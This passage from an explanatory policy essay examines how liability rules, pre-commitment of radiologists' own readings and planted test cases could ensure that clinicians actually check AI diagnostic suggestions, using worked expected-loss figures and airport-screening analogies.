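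Employers can evade caseload rules by setting a generous official limit and then paying staff per scan. They can also record how long each scan was open, but that is little evidence of a real check if the radiologist was on the phone.

### Protection for a documented assessment

Even with enough time and no penalty for disagreeing, people may not bother to check. A legislature could give them a reason to check by protecting them from liability if they documented an independent assessment of the case, and leaving them fully liable otherwise.

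The table applies this rule to the earlier checking example, in which a check takes 2 units of effort, catches 80% of the AI's errors and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where the AI was right.

| AI error rate | User's expected liability without a check | User's cost with a check | Total loss to society without a check | Total loss to society with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.5 |
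| 3% | 3 | 2 | 3 | At least 5 |

The rule works well at a 10% error rate because the user checks and society gains. At 3%, the user still checks, but society loses. Only a third of the check's alarms are correct at that rate, so it is best to ignore them, which leaves the AI's 3 units of harm plus 2 units of wasted effort. If users acted on the alarms, the loss would be about 7.5 units.

The rule makes users check whenever the AI is wrong more than 2% of the time, but this check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 8%. The duty to check should therefore depend on how accurate the AI is for that kind of case. Suppose the 3% average error rate is made up of an 11% rate in a fifth of cases, such as scans of patients who have had brain surgery, and a 1% rate in the rest. Checking only that fifth would reduce society's loss from 3 to about 2.5.

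The duty should also depend on what the user knows. If access to lab results cut the check's false alarms from 5% to 1%, checking would be worthwhile whenever the AI was wrong more than about 3.7% of the time. These thresholds assume that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. When a missed bleed is far worse than another scan, checking can be worthwhile even if the AI is wrong much less often.

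Full protection also removes the user's financial reason to act on what the check finds. The law could require users to follow their recorded assessment in the final decision or explain why they did not. Under full protection, a patient injured despite a careful check would lose their claim against the user, so the hospital or an insurance fund would have to pay if legislators wanted the patient compensated.

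A milder version would treat the record as strong evidence of care without granting immunity. Courts could do this under existing negligence law, but professional bodies would have to define an adequate assessment for each kind of case. Texas already has a related requirement for behaviour analysts, who, according to Manatt Health, must personally review AI-assisted treatment materials and document in the client's file that they verified them. This puts the paperwork on people who use the AI's work, whereas the FSMB's guidance puts more of it on people who disagree with the AI. Manatt Health's description mentions no protection from liability for analysts who comply.

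### When the record becomes a ritual

Nobody can observe mental effort, so a rule that rewards documentation may produce records without real checking. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion article, argues that clicking "sign" is not authorship, and that few institutions have clear policies on how much engagement with an AI recommendation must be documented. Generative AI makes the problem worse, because the software that suggests a diagnosis could also write a convincing account of the doctor's independent reasoning.

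Suppose that pasting in such an account takes 0.2 units of effort, compared with 2 for a real check. If courts always accept these accounts, everyone will paste one in. At a 10% AI error rate, a real check becomes the better choice only if courts recognise more than 18% of the false records in cases that end in harm. A more accurate AI makes false records safer to write because fewer cases reach court, so at a 3% error rate courts would have to recognise more than 60% of the false records in those cases.

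Equal treatment, evidence of error rates and protection from retaliation make honest disagreement safer, but they don't show whether anyone looked at the scan. A duty to provide time and training doesn't show this either, though a regulator can inspect staffing levels. The objection applies most strongly to protection for a documented assessment. Recording a judgment before the AI's answer appears solves part of the problem, and planted test cases solve more of it.

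### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

If the software locks and timestamps the radiologist's own reading before showing the AI's result, the radiologist can't copy the AI. In a study, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had worked in this order, though perhaps only because the radiologist had taken an extra look. Two of the study's researchers, Michael Bernstein and Brian Sheppard, stress careful documentation in an interview for AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026).

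The first judgment also gives a court better evidence of how the user used the AI's suggestion. A radiologist who first reported a bleed and then accepted the AI's mistaken all-clear would have to explain the change, which would make it harder to use the AI's agreement as an excuse.

Users could still rush the first reading. In Stockholm, where about 4.5% of scans showed a bleed, a radiologist who entered "no bleed" every time without looking would have been right about 95.5% of the time but found none of the bleeds. To detect this, the hospital would have to count how many actual bleeds the first judgments found. Radiologists might also protect themselves with vague entries such as "bleed not excluded", so the form should require a definite answer or a probability.

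Hospitals may find it hard to keep the AI's answer hidden, because some tools move suspected bleeds to the top of the reading list, which reveals the result. Removing that feature could delay urgent treatment. The extra reading also takes time, though some health systems already accept a similar burden. In several countries, according to AJMC, two radiologists routinely read certain scans, particularly in cancer screening.

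A hospital could limit the burden by hiding the AI's answer on a random sample of scans and on all scans of types the tool often gets wrong. The hospital could adopt this rule without new legislation if the developer built the software to allow it. A court or insurer would then have to decide how much credit to give the record.

### Planted test cases

Airports have long tested whether baggage screeners are paying attention. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it, and the screener learns after responding that the threat was fake.

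A hospital could do the same with AI suggestions by adding old scans with known diagnoses to the reading list, some with a deliberately wrong AI result. The share of planted errors that radiologists caught would measure checking directly, without anyone having to explain their reasoning in writing. The hospital would also need to plant scans with correct AI results, because otherwise a radiologist who rejected every AI result would get a perfect score.

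A few planted errors are enough to expose someone who never checks the AI's suggestions. If five errors are planted, a radiologist who always follows the AI would miss them all, while one who normally catches 80% of the AI's errors would miss them all only about once in 3,000 times. Distinguishing careful radiologists from less careful ones takes more tests. If 20 errors are planted and passing requires catching at least 13, the radiologist who normally catches 80% would fail about 3% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass about 13% of the time.

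Planting errors may also improve attention, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching artificial images resembling baggage X-rays missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The best Stockholm tool made about one error in every 70 scans, so a radiologist who read 50 scans a day would see fewer than one error a day on average. Planting one a day would more than double that rate, but it might make the radiologist trust the tool less than it deserved.

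Airports also show the limits of such tests. A good score on artificial images does not guarantee that the wider system works. American airports had used projected threats for years when ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they don't show that the projected images were useless.

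Radiologists could learn to recognise planted scans, for example because the patient has no earlier records. Hospitals could also plant easy errors to make their oversight look effective. An accreditation body or regulator could reduce both problems by supplying the cases itself. The hospital would also have to ensure that nobody treated a fictional patient and that the extra scans didn't delay urgent ones.

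Test results could support a liability rule that required less paperwork. A radiologist who regularly caught planted errors could use that record as evidence of careful practice, instead of documenting every agreement with the AI. The court would still have to consider the disputed case, because the record would not prove that the radiologist had examined that scan. If most of a hospital's radiologists failed the tests, the more likely cause would be the tool, the training or the workload, and the hospital should be held responsible.

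Hospitals may avoid running the tests if patients' lawyers can demand the results. The Right to Override Act could make this worse because it would generally prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or overrides the AI, except in malpractice cases. A hospital might therefore be unable to share a radiologist's scores with their trainer, while a patient's lawyer could still obtain them. Legislators could instead let hospitals use the scores for training and keep them out of court unless the radiologist relied on them in their defense, though juries would then mainly see good scores.
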